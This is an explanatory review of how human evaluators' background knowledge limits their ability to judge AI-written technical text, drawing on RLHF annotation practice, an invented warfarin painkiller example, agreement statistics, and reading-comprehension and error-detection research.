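# Background knowledge as a limit on human evaluators judging AI-written technical text

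## What are human evaluators asked to judge, and what must they know to judge it?

In human evaluation of AI output, people rate, compare or check what an AI system has written. Companies use it to train large language models, and researchers use it to measure how good those models are. Much of the material is technical text, meaning text whose correctness depends on specialist facts, methods or reasoning, such as a medical answer, a proof, a research report or a program. The evaluators, whom companies also call annotators or raters, vary widely in expertise. A domain expert works on the exact subject of the text, a near-expert has training in the wider field, and a non-expert has training in neither. Background knowledge is what an evaluator knows about the subject before starting to read. The knowledge gap is anything more the evaluator would need to know to judge the text correctly.

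### Where human judgements enter

The best-known use of human judgments is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual argument for this method, repeated in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The winning answer only has to beat the other one, and sometimes both are wrong.

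AI companies buy many of these judgements. Mercor, a start-up that sells them training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors who grade models' answers under contract in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Ordinary users also contribute when ChatGPT occasionally shows them two responses and asks which is better, though *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that this data comes without quality control. Outsiders often know very little about the qualifications of paid raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found only broad statements from Google on how it trained or screened the people who labelled data for its Gemini models.

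Benchmarks need human graders wherever a program cannot check the result. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabeled AI and human deliverables. The project's professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a single comparison took over an hour. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and data analysis, works similarly. The headline figure in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is the share of projects on which evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

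An hour of expert time per comparison is expensive, so developers would like to use an AI judge instead, a language model that rates the output of other models. They still need people to check whether the AI judge can be trusted. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so their judgments are a rather imprecise standard for checking an AI judge.

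Lastly, human evaluators audit finished work before somebody relies on it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional could save by reviewing a model's draft, asking for another if it was unsatisfactory, and doing the job by hand if no draft would do. The saving is real only to the extent that the reviewer recognises an unsatisfactory draft, because any error the reviewer misses goes to the client.

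### One comparison, from prompt to reward

Companies rarely publish both their human comparisons and the instructions their evaluators followed. NVIDIA published both with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 40,000 comparisons, so readers can follow one item from start to finish.

Three to five annotators, working independently, compare two different models' responses to a question that a real user typed into a chatbot. They choose a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), or declare neither valid, and justify the choice in a sentence or two. Under the wider guidelines, they also rate each response separately for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes such as "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing". They may use a search engine but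 not AI tools.

Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores closest to one another and rounded their average, discarding the item if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose four annotators give +2, +2, +1 and −2. The −2 is dropped and the result is +2, which clearly favors Response 2. This rule protects the data from careless annotators, but it also removes the only informed score if the dissenter alone knew that Response 2 contained a serious mistake.

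The surviving pair is used to train the reward model to score the preferred reply above the other, and the reward model is then used to train the chatbot. The pair preserves very little of the annotator's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer reply. The label does not record whether the rater chose it for the correct name or the careful tone, and a rater who did not know who governs South Africa could have given the same label.

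Wang and colleagues considered knowledge when recruiting annotators. Those for science and mathematics needed a degree in a relevant subject, and those for code needed work experience in software engineering. On most questions, an annotator who meets these requirements is a near-expert. A chemistry degree, for example, covers a lot of chemistry that its holder has never worked on. Annotators outside the code pool had to skip tasks with non-trivial code, and everyone had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

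### Understanding, noticing, weighing

A request of the kind that NVIDIA's annotators skipped shows what a judgement consists of. Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks which painkiller to use for a headache, and a model produces this invented answer:

> Warfarin works by blocking the recycling of vitamin K, which the liver needs to make clotting factors. Ibuprofen does not act on vitamin K, so it is a better choice than paracetamol for your headache. It helps to keep the amount of green vegetables you eat steady from week to week.

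The recommendation to take ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous. Ibuprofen weakens platelets, the blood cells that plug a wound, and can make the stomach bleed, so combining it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Doctors normally suggest paracetamol instead. The recommendation also omits that several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, so a patient who needs paracetamol for longer should tell the clinic.

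The evaluator first has to understand the answer, which takes some vocabulary and the knowledge that connects its sentences. The mention of green vegetables, for example, seems unrelated unless the reader knows that they are rich in vitamin K. Still, an educated non-expert can follow the gist, and the answer's three sentences are consistent with each other. An evaluator could fully understand this answer and approve it.

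To notice the error, an evaluator must know what ibuprofen does to platelets and the stomach, which the text doesn't mention. The reason given for the recommendation is true, since ibuprofen does not act on vitamin K, so a partly informed evaluator who looks up only that claim will find it confirmed and may become more confident in the answer. The omission is even harder to notice because there is no sentence about prolonged use of paracetamol to look up, and the evaluator needs an idea of what a complete answer would contain. Lambert's argument that judging is easier than writing is much weaker here, because a person who can spot both faults knows nearly enough to have written the correct answer.

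Finally, the evaluator has to weigh the faults against the merits. Suppose the rival response is one line of advice to ask a pharmacist, which is safe but not very informative. NVIDIA instructed its annotators to consider the overall impact of mistakes rather than count them. In its example, a response that names the right winner of Euro 2024 but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets only the winner wrong. Any reader can see why, but in the warfarin case the evaluator has to know how likely and how severe the bleeding is. An evaluator who vaguely remembers that the two drugs "don't go well together" might mark the answer down a little and still prefer it to the rival for its clear explanation.

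Developers sometimes let evaluators decide how to weigh different qualities against each other. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports on four dimensions with no fixed weights, partly to capture the trade-offs people make on their own. This is sensible when the trade-off is a matter of taste, but when it depends on the consequences of an error, an evaluator who doesn't know those consequences has to guess the weights.

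### Knowledge, time, effort and sources

An evaluator may approve the warfarin answer because they don't know about platelets, or they may know but have only ninety seconds for the task, be tired and skim, or half remember the problem and have no way to look it up. Each case appears in the data as one accepted wrong answer, but the remedies differ. A study that compares well-paid specialists with hurried crowdworkers changes several of these conditions at once.

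The time and sources available to evaluators vary a lot between projects. GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on a comparison. The organisers encouraged the research-report annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair, and flagged and resampled anything finished in under three. NVIDIA's annotators could search the web, but only for sources that weren't paywalled, which excludes much of the medical literature.

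Some error has nothing to do with knowledge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they picked the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They needed no specialist knowledge to be consistent, so the inconsistency is better described as noise, and any study of knowledge gaps has to allow for some noise.

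The clearest way to separate the limits is to change one and hold the others fixed, for example by giving the same people more time, or by giving them a textbook but no extra time. The limits still interact. Evaluators can look up what they don't know, but that takes time, and a domain expert often needs less time because there is less to look up. Statistical models of feedback tend to blur the distinction further. Liu and colleagues describe a common approach that gives each annotator one number for reliability or expertise. A careless expert and a diligent novice could end up with the same number. The survey itself notes a related weakness, that one annotator may be dependable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others.

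### False acceptance, agreement and calibration

Research on evaluators repeatedly uses three measures, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. In the example, two non-experts, Ana and Ben, each read the same 100 technical answers, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and accept or reject every one.

| | Both accept | Only Ana accepts | Only Ben accepts | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
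| Correct answers | 52 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| All answers | 78 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 100 |

False acceptance means judging a wrong text to be correct, and its rate is the share of wrong texts that the evaluator accepts. Ana and Ben each accept 30 of the 40 wrong answers, a rate of 75 percent.

Agreement is how often evaluators give the same verdict. Ana and Ben agree on 86 of 100 answers, but each of them accepts 85, and two people who accepted that many at random would agree 74.5 percent of the time on average. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the largest possible gain over chance: (0.86 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.45. Neither figure measures correctness. Ana is right on 65 answers, because she accepts 55 correct ones and rejects 10 wrong ones, while a person who accepted everything unread would be right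 on 60.

Published kappas also depend on how the ratings were collected and filtered. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, and also the removal of outlying scores and items with high disagreement. Removing these raises the measured agreement.

Calibration is how closely an evaluator's confidence matches how often they are right. If Ana is 90 percent confident in each verdict, about 90 out of 100 should be correct. If only 65 are, she is badly overconfident, and anyone who uses her confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck will recheck too few.

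Adding evaluators and taking a majority vote helps correct occasional mistakes, but it can make a wrong verdict more likely when most of the evaluators lack the same background knowledge. If three people each have a 25 percent chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority accepts it is about 16 percent. If each has a 75 percent chance, as Ana does, the majority's chance rises to about 84 percent.

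### A preference or a piece of evidence

All of this assumes that a rating can be wrong. A click on "Response 2 is better" can report the rater's preference, in which case it can hardly be wrong, or it can be evidence about a fact. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a talk that accompanies the textbook, says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", as with the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. The 3,603 people who labelled data for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to follow their own opinions and not an external standard.

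Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers seldom make clear which of three roles they want annotators to fill. Under *extension*, annotators try to judge as the designers would. OpenAI openly took this approach for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and its selection process counted against candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Under *evidence*, annotators supply information that the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Under *authority*, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public, much as a small legislature would.

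The roles call for different people. Annotators with authority should come from a random or representative sample, and usually so should those who provide evidence of public preferences. Annotators who provide evidence of facts should have expertise in the domain, for example when they judge whether a model has a medication dose right, which is Coyne's example. Coyne adds that measures of agreement suit factual questions, where annotators should converge, but not tasks meant to record differences within a population.

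A knowledge gap therefore does far more damage to ratings that serve as evidence of facts than to ratings that express preferences. Ana's acceptance of the warfarin answer is bad evidence, whereas no fact about pharmacology could show that she is wrong to prefer a neutral tone to an excited one. A gap can still affect preferences, because people often prefer an answer for what they believe it will do for them. A patient who likes the ibuprofen advice wants a headache cured without harm, and would presumably drop the preference on learning about the bleeding. The gap also matters for extension, since designers who want true answers need annotators who can recognise them, as Coyne acknowledges.

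In practice, evaluators often have to judge all of these with a single click. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne suspects that such instructions leave people unsure whose standard to apply, which may partly explain why annotators agree so little. Coyne proposes splitting the judgement into separate dimensions and recruiting evaluators for each. A pharmacist would then check the warfarin answer for accuracy, while almost anyone could rate its tone. Somebody would still have to decide how much the tone counts when the two ratings conflict.

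## How much does understanding a text depend on what the reader already knows?

Evaluators can hardly judge a technical text they can't follow, and psychologists have long studied what readers need to follow a text. They have worked mostly with schoolchildren, usually measuring understanding by asking them to retell what they read or answer questions about it. There is good evidence that knowledge of the subject has a sizeable effect. Some writers on education conclude that it matters more than reading skill, but the evidence for that is thinner, and the example people cite most often is a single experiment about baseball.

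### From sentences to a situation model

The psychologist Walter Kintsch developed an influential account of comprehension. In *Comprehension*, he and Rawson divide the process into levels, though they don't claim that the mind stores each level separately. The reader recognises the words, works out the grammar and combines word meanings into propositions, each a single idea. The reader then links propositions that concern the same thing or are related in another way, such as cause and effect, and groups them under the text's main topics. Kintsch calls the result the textbase, which holds little more than the literal content of the sentences.

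Sentences leave gaps, which readers fill by inference. In Kintsch and Rawson's example, "Fred parked the car. He locked the door", readers can connect the door to the car only because they know that cars have doors. Other inferences need only the text. If Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim, a reader who has never heard of any of them can work out that Fred is taller than Tim. Similarly, a careful non-expert reading a mathematical proof may follow the steps on the page but get stuck where the writer relies on an unstated theorem.

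The reader builds a situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes, by combining the textbase with prior knowledge. Kintsch and Rawson illustrate this with two sentences about the heart, which explain that blood flows from the atria down into the ventricles through openings with one-way valves, like trapdoors. The situation model is a rough diagram of a heart with two halves, each with an upper and a lower chamber and a valve between them. Most of that diagram comes from what the reader already knew or had read earlier. Someone without that knowledge could recite the sentences and say that they are about valves, but could not make correct inferences about how the heart works, such as what would happen if a valve leaked.

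Readers recall relevant knowledge quickly and almost without effort in a familiar field, but they have to search memory deliberately when an explanatory text covers an unfamiliar subject. Working memory can hold only about four chunks of information at a time. *The Role of Background Knowledge in Reading Comprehension* (Smith, Snow and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes available knowledge, which is somewhere in long-term memory, from accessible knowledge, which the reader can retrieve easily. An evaluator who half remembers a fact might therefore retrieve it in ten minutes but not in one.

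### Two passages without a subject

Bransford and Johnson (1972), in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*, showed that people may get little from a text's literal content without a mental model of the situation it describes. One of their passages describes washing clothes without naming the activity. It begins, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups", then advises against doing too many things at once and warns that a mistake can be expensive. Bransford and Johnson told some listeners the topic beforehand, some only afterwards and some not at all, and counted how many of the passage's 18 ideas each person recalled. Knowing the topic improved recall only for those told beforehand.

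The other passage opens with "If the balloons popped, the sound wouldn't be able to carry", and then mentions a closed window, a broken wire and a broken instrument string as other possible problems. It makes sense to anyone who has seen the accompanying picture, in which a man with a guitar serenades a woman high up in a building, and balloons hold his loudspeaker at her window. The passage contains 14 ideas. People who heard it once without the picture recalled 3.6 of them on average, and people who heard it twice recalled 3.8. Those who saw the picture first recalled 8.0. Seeing it afterwards did not help (3.6), and a picture with the same objects that did not show how they worked together helped very little (4.0).

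Hearing the passage a second time did almost nothing to make up for the missing context, which helps separate the effect of knowledge from that of time and effort. But the listeners already knew what laundry is. They lacked a cue to use that knowledge, and Bransford and Johnson had written the passages to leave that cue out. An evaluator of a medical answer usually has the opposite problem, because they can tell the topic from the question but don't know the pharmacology.

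### The baseball study

Researchers used baseball to study people who lack the knowledge itself, because some people know the game thoroughly and others hardly at all. In 1979 Chiesi, Spilich and Voss had adults of equal reading ability listen to an account of half an inning, one team's turn at bat. Those who knew a lot about baseball recalled more of the account, and their recall followed the structure of the game more closely. The experiment could not show whether knowledge makes up for weak reading, since all the participants read equally well.

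Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, studied this question with 64 American seventh and eighth graders. They first gave a multiple-choice test on baseball to all 624 pupils in those grades at one school. Teachers read the questions aloud so that weak readers would not be at a disadvantage. They then formed four groups of 16 by combining high or low baseball knowledge with high or low reading comprehension. "High" meant above the 70th percentile on the relevant test, and "low" meant below the 30th.

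Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning, divided into five parts. After each part, the pupil re-enacted the play by moving wooden figures around a model field, then retold it in words. The pupil next answered some questions about school, which were meant to clear the passage from working memory, then summarised the whole passage and sorted 22 of its sentences by importance. Recht and Leslie measured how much each pupil got right and how closely the pupil's answers matched those of seven men who had played semi-professional baseball.

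| Average score | Maximum | Good readers, high knowledge | Poor readers, high knowledge | Good readers, low knowledge | Poor readers, low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moves in the re-enactment | 40 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Ideas retold | 197 | 131.5 | 113.8 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Ideas in the summary | 197 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Importance ratings that matched the players' | 16 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

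Recht and Leslie found that pupils who knew baseball did better on every measure when good and poor readers were taken together, and these differences were statistically significant. Reading ability had no significant effect in a joint test across all eight measures. There was also no significant interaction between knowledge and reading ability, and so no sign that knowledge helped one type of reader more than the other. Poor readers who knew baseball retold far more ideas than good readers who didn't. Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge of a subject can make up for poor readers' generally low ability.

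Sorting sentences by importance is the closest of these tasks to an evaluator's work, because it calls for a judgement about the text. Knowledge had a much smaller effect on the sorting (about 0.8 within-group standard deviations) than on the retelling (about 2.3). Even the pupils who knew baseball matched the players on fewer than half of the ratings.

### What the missing effect of reading skill proves

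In *Some context on context*, Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn accept the effect of knowledge, which they consider obvious, but dispute what Recht and Leslie inferred about reading skill. They argue that failing to find a significant effect is not evidence that there is none, particularly with only 16 pupils in a group. Recht and Leslie had also excluded poor readers who scored below the 30th percentile in vocabulary, to avoid problems with recognising words, and so left out the children who struggle most. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn conclude that the groups did not really differ in reading skill, so the experiment provides no evidence about the relative importance of skill and knowledge.

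The passage was probably too easy to reveal such differences. Recht and Leslie had simplified it to an early fifth-grade level, and pupils could ask the examiner about unfamiliar words. In a discussion of his post *Prior Knowledge, Or He Isn't Going to Pick on the Baseball Study* (2020), Shanahan agreed with a reader that because the passage was easy, differences between the pupils' results came mainly from their knowledge of baseball.

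Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn are right about null results, and the published averages support them. Good readers retold about 19 more ideas than poor readers with similar knowledge, while knowledge made a difference of about 64. One can calculate a separate test of reading ability for each measure from the averages and error terms. The F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, is about 7 for the retelling and nearly 10 for the re-enactment, and the usual cut-off is 4. Recht and Leslie did not report these tests because the joint test fell just short of significance.

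These figures also count against the claim that the groups did not differ. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn treat two averages as indistinguishable when the groups' standard deviations overlap, but a standard deviation measures how much individual pupils vary. The uncertainty in the average of 16 pupils is a quarter as large. So reading skill probably helped, and knowledge helped about three times as much in the retelling. That ratio comes from one easy passage and from groups at the two ends of each scale, and a harder text or a wider range of readers could change it considerably.

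Wexler, in *Clearing Up Misconceptions About "the Baseball Study"*, defends the experiment against other critics but does not address the argument about null results. The education researchers Reynolds and Hattan complain that baseball passages test jargon and trivia, such as "a can of corn" for a fly ball, and that they favour boys. Boys made up 22 of the 32 pupils with high knowledge and only 10 of the 32 with low knowledge. Wexler answers that studies using topics less associated with boys, such as the Vietnam War, gave similar results. Wexler also replies that texts on molecular biology are full of jargon too, and that people who know the terms usually know something about the subject. The reply about jargon is fair for technical text. Wexler accepts, however, that baseball knowledge might not have helped the poor readers much if their text had been a doctoral dissertation about baseball.

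Other experiments provide some support. Shanahan called the baseball study a one-off, and the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham replied in the comments with two similar studies. In one, Schneider, Körkel and Weinert had German pupils hear and read a story about a soccer match and later fill in 20 blanks in the text. According to Wexler's second-hand account, weak readers who knew soccer scored 16.4, while strong readers who knew little about it scored 11.1. This comparison doesn't depend on a null result, so part of Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn's objection doesn't apply to it.

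Close replications of the baseball study are rare. Bokhove (2024), in *Primary reading research*, cites a review by Reynolds and colleagues that counted 19 baseball studies between 1978 and 2018. Only one used Recht and Leslie's measures, and its participants were 45 boys in a dropout-prevention programme. Smith and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of primary-school children on a wider range of subjects. They found that weak readers with a lot of background knowledge could compensate "somewhat" for their poor reading, a more modest conclusion than Recht and Leslie's, based on broader evidence. They also point to research in which children failed to understand a text despite knowing the necessary facts, for example because they did not pick out the relevant ones.

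### A threshold of knowledge

The baseball study compared only readers with high and low knowledge. A larger study shows what may happen between those levels. O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, gave 3,534 high-school students a test of background knowledge about ecology and then a reading-comprehension test on the same subject. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*, the 34 comprehension questions required students to summarise, recognise opinions and incorrect information, and apply what they had read.

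An ordinary regression would draw one straight line through the students' scores, on the assumption that each extra point of knowledge goes with the same gain in comprehension. Broken-line regression lets the line bend once. If K is a student's knowledge score and c is the point where the line bends, the model is:

- for K up to c: comprehension = a + b₁K
- for K above c: comprehension = a + b₁c + b₂(K − c)

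The two pieces meet at c. The analysis estimates c, the starting level a, and the slopes b₁ and b₂ together from the data, typically by choosing the values that give the smallest total squared error.

O'Reilly and colleagues found the threshold at a knowledge score of about 33.5, or 59 percent correct. Below that point, one standard deviation more knowledge went with 0.18 standard deviations more comprehension, compared with 0.81 above it. Some words, including "ecosystem" and "habitat", were better than others at predicting which side of the threshold a student was on.

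Kintsch's account suggests one explanation. A few scattered facts about ecology may not help a reader connect many sentences, so they add little until the reader knows enough to build a rough situation model. After that, the reader can connect each new fact to the model. If that is right, a short briefing could be quite valuable to a near-expert but nearly useless to a complete novice.

The data don't establish this, because O'Reilly and colleagues measured students' knowledge but did not change it. Students who guess on much of both tests would also produce a flat line at the low end, whatever the role of knowledge. The 59 percent figure depends on how hard this test was, and the result needs repeating on other subjects before anyone relies on a threshold for, say, pharmacology.

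Reading skill seems to have a threshold of its own. In *Decoding and reading comprehension*, Wang, Sabatini and colleagues (2019) studied decoding, the ability to turn written letters into words. Below a certain level of decoding, the relation between decoding and comprehension became unpredictable, and pupils below that level made no progress in comprehension over the next three years. They included 38 percent of fifth-graders and 19 percent of tenth-graders. Knowing the subject of a text would not have been enough for pupils who could not read its words.

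### The 2025 meta-analysis

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. *Content Knowledge and Comprehension* (Kim and Cao, *Psychological Bulletin*, October 2025) combined 441 correlations from 108 studies with 68,301 participants. Content knowledge correlated with comprehension at r = .41, for both reading and listening. Variation in knowledge was therefore associated with about 17 percent of the variation in comprehension scores (r² ≈ .17).

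That is a considerable share for one factor, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest is measurement error, since a short quiz captures only part of what a person knows, and imprecise tests lower a correlation. Factors other than the effect of knowledge on comprehension raise the correlation. Children who read well learn more from reading, and general ability probably improves both scores.

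Studies that teach the content avoid much of this ambiguity. Kim and Cao found 55 of them, with 18,540 participants, and expressed the results as g, the difference between taught and untaught groups in standard deviations. Teaching raised content knowledge by a very large 1.36 and reading comprehension by 0.44. With a g of 0.44, an average pupil in the taught group would do better than about 67 percent of the untaught group. On listening comprehension the effect was only 0.13, which was not significant. The effect on reading also varied a great deal with the kind of teaching, test and study:

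| Studies compared | Effect on reading comprehension (g) |
|---|---|
| Activating knowledge / building knowledge | 0.66 / 0.19 |
| Researchers' own tests / standardised tests | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| "N of 1" designs / other designs | 0.67 / 0.18 |

Activating knowledge means prompting readers to use what they already know, much as Bransford and Johnson did by announcing the topic, while building it means teaching them something new. An evaluator who has never learned how ibuprofen affects platelets has no such knowledge to activate, so the estimate for building knowledge, 0.19, is more relevant. With an effect of that size, the average taught pupil would do better than about 58 percent of untaught pupils.

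The other comparisons are also reasons to be careful with the overall 0.44. Tests written by researchers tend to stay closer to the material they taught than standardised tests do. In an "N of 1" design, each comparison rests on a single case, so anything unusual about that case can be mistaken for an effect of the teaching. The three comparisons may also overlap, if the studies that activated knowledge tended to use the tests or designs that produce larger effects.

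Timing may partly explain why building knowledge achieves so little. Learning & the Brain's *The Complex Relationship between Knowledge and Reading* describes a study in which pupils benefited from receiving knowledge immediately before they read, but not a month or more beforehand. In the discussion under Shanahan's post, Willingham suggested another reason, which is that new facts may help only after the reader has integrated them with other long-term knowledge, and this takes longer than an hour in a laboratory. Both explanations suggest that years of training could have a large effect even if brief teaching has a small one. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about the effect of briefing a non-expert than about the difference between a non-expert and a pharmacologist.

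### Does knowledge dominate?

Background knowledge contributes to comprehension but does not generally dominate it. The correlation between the two is only .41, and teaching people new content improves their comprehension only a little. In the baseball study, knowledge had a much larger effect than reading skill, but the passage was easy and the sample did not include the weakest readers. Smith and colleagues' review, which covers more subjects, found that knowledge only partly compensates for weak reading skill.

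The word is easier to defend for particular texts. Comprehension can fail almost completely when a passage leaves out something essential that the reader cannot supply, as in the balloon passage. An average across many studies will understate this because it mixes texts that require special knowledge with texts nearly everyone can follow. Technical prose for specialists leaves out a great deal, little of which is common knowledge. It is reasonable to expect a stronger effect there than .41, but this is an inference from Kintsch's account, and research on schoolchildren has not measured it.

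The relative importance of knowledge also depends on who is reading. In a class where some children can barely decode a sentence, reading skill will explain many of the differences in comprehension. Reading skill varies much less among evaluators who all hold degrees and read fluently, so subject knowledge could explain more of the differences between them, even if it affects comprehension in the same way in both groups.

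### From pupils to evaluators

Kintsch's account is mainly about skilled adult readers, and some of the supporting experiments used adults. Kintsch and Rawson describe one that is particularly close to an evaluator's task. Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1988) gave physics texts to beginners, who had taken two or three undergraduate courses, and to people with graduate training. Some sentences were written either as a definition or as a statement of fact, with the same content. Beginners rated these sentences as more important when they were written as definitions. The advanced readers rated both versions the same, presumably because they could judge the content directly.

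The beginners' rule was sensible, since definitions often are important, but it led them to judge sentences by their form. Other experiments in Kintsch and Rawson's chapter found similar habits in readers generally. People were more likely to list a concept as a main topic if the text repeated the same label for it, whether or not the concept was important, and they tended to take the first sentence as the theme. An evaluator who cannot weigh the content of an AI-written report may likewise rely on its headings, repetitions and opening summary.

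Adults bring more general knowledge to a text than children. Shanahan reports that he and his wife have made sense of classic works of physics, biology and economics without a proper background in them. Wexler replies that both have doctorates, and that broad academic knowledge, vocabulary and familiarity with complex sentences are background too. If so, an educated non-expert may start well ahead of a seventh-grader and still lack the one fact a medical answer depends on. AI-written text may also explain more than a baseball commentary, which would make it easier to follow.

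The larger difference is that Recht and Leslie tested recall, while an evaluator has to decide whether to believe the passage. They scored recall against the passage itself, so a pupil who accurately retold an impossible baseball play would have received full marks for it. A reader can recall a passage well and still misjudge whether it is true, and an expert could reject a wrong answer after one sentence and remember nothing else in it.

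Prior knowledge can also be wrong. Lipson (1982), in *Learning New Information from Text*, found that average and poor readers were better at learning something completely new than at correcting a mistaken belief. When the text contradicted what they believed, they answered from their belief. That is an error in a comprehension test, but an evaluator is right to keep a true belief when the text is wrong. An evaluator who does the same with a false belief rejects correct answers, a mistake that someone with no opinion might avoid.

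Finally, people who heard Bransford and Johnson's passages without context could tell that they did not understand them. A non-expert reading the warfarin answer has no such warning, because they can easily form a coherent situation model in which ibuprofen is the safer painkiller.

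## How do readers notice that a technical claim is wrong?

Readers judge whether a claim is true by comparing it with what they already know and with the rest of the text, a process psychologists call validation. Many psychologists used to treat validation as a separate stage that follows comprehension and takes effort. Later experiments suggest that people check some claims quickly and without trying, but only when they have the relevant knowledge. Even knowledgeable readers miss many errors. Reviewers of medical papers, for example, find only about a third of the serious errors that researchers deliberately insert into the papers.

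### Checking without trying

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991 that people at first accept whatever they understand, and that rejecting it afterwards takes mental effort, so a distracted person may go on believing it. In one of the supporting experiments, people learned made-up facts, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials they also had to press a key when they heard a tone. They later tended to misjudge the false statements from those trials as true, but did not tend to misjudge the true ones as false.

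Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) pointed out in *You don't have to believe everything you read* that nobody has background knowledge about made-up facts, so they repeated the experiment with statements about real things. Twelve students first rated 288 statements so that the researchers could pick some on which people have firm beliefs ("Soft soap is edible") and others on which they have weak ones ("Krypton is a noble gas"). Another 36 students then learned 96 of the statements with their labels, hearing the tone on half the trials, and later answered quick yes-or-no questions about them.

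When people had weak beliefs about a false statement, the distracting tone reduced correct answers from 55 to 45 percent. When their beliefs were strong, correct answers fell from 83 to 79 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. (Late answers counted as wrong, so guessing would score below 50 percent.) Distraction may therefore also harm people who know the subject, but it clearly did more harm to those who didn't, even though they had seen the word "false" on the screen.

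The second experiment used no labels and only statements about which people had firm beliefs. Richter and colleagues told half of the 38 students to remember whether each statement was true and the other half just to remember the statements. The two groups did not differ significantly, and accuracy was 82 percent with or without the tone. This suggests that people check familiar claims even when nobody asks them to, but the evidence is weak because, by the researchers' calculation, the experiment had only a 58 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the instructions.

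The third experiment is more convincing because the truth of the statements had nothing to do with the task. Thirty-two students saw three-word sentences one word at a time and judged whether the last word was spelled correctly. They took 744 milliseconds on average to confirm a correct spelling when the sentence was true and 893 when it was false. Apparently they had noticed that the sentence was false, and the urge to answer "no" delayed the correct answer, "yes". A fourth experiment, with faster presentation, also found the reverse effect in true sentences, where people were slower to report a misspelling than to confirm a correct spelling.

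Richter and colleagues conclude that readers can reject false claims quickly if their knowledge is accessible, certain and relevant. They think Gilbert's account still holds for readers who know little about the subject, such as laypeople reading medical information. Non-expert evaluators of AI-written technical text are in the same position.

These experiments used very short sentences about everyday matters. A reader needs only one belief to reject "Soft soap is edible", but the warfarin answer is harder to reject. A pharmacist probably knows "no ibuprofen with warfarin" as a single fact and would notice the bad recommendation immediately. A biology graduate who knows what platelets do would have to work out the danger, and would need time and some reason to start.

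Readers who cannot check a claim may judge its source instead. In an experiment in *When does source information help?* (2020), participants were more likely to rate a statement as true if it was attributed to a more competent source. This effect was much larger for uncertain statements than for clearly true or false ones. An evaluator who knows nothing about warfarin might similarly rely on how competent the model seems.

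### The Moses illusion

People also miss errors that contradict what they know. Most people asked how many of each animal Moses took aboard the ark answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) confirmed that people overlook many such errors even though they later show they know the right answer.

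The Moses illusion depends on how closely the wrong word is related to the right one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, and the illusion disappears if the question names Nixon. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) attributes people's responses to competing intuitions, some correct and some incorrect. The effect of relatedness helps to reconcile the illusion with the spelling experiments, where many of the false sentences were absurd. A quick check seems to catch claims that are far from what the reader knows and miss those that are nearly right. Ibuprofen and paracetamol are both common painkillers, so a tired doctor who knows the difference could still fail to notice that a text names the wrong one.

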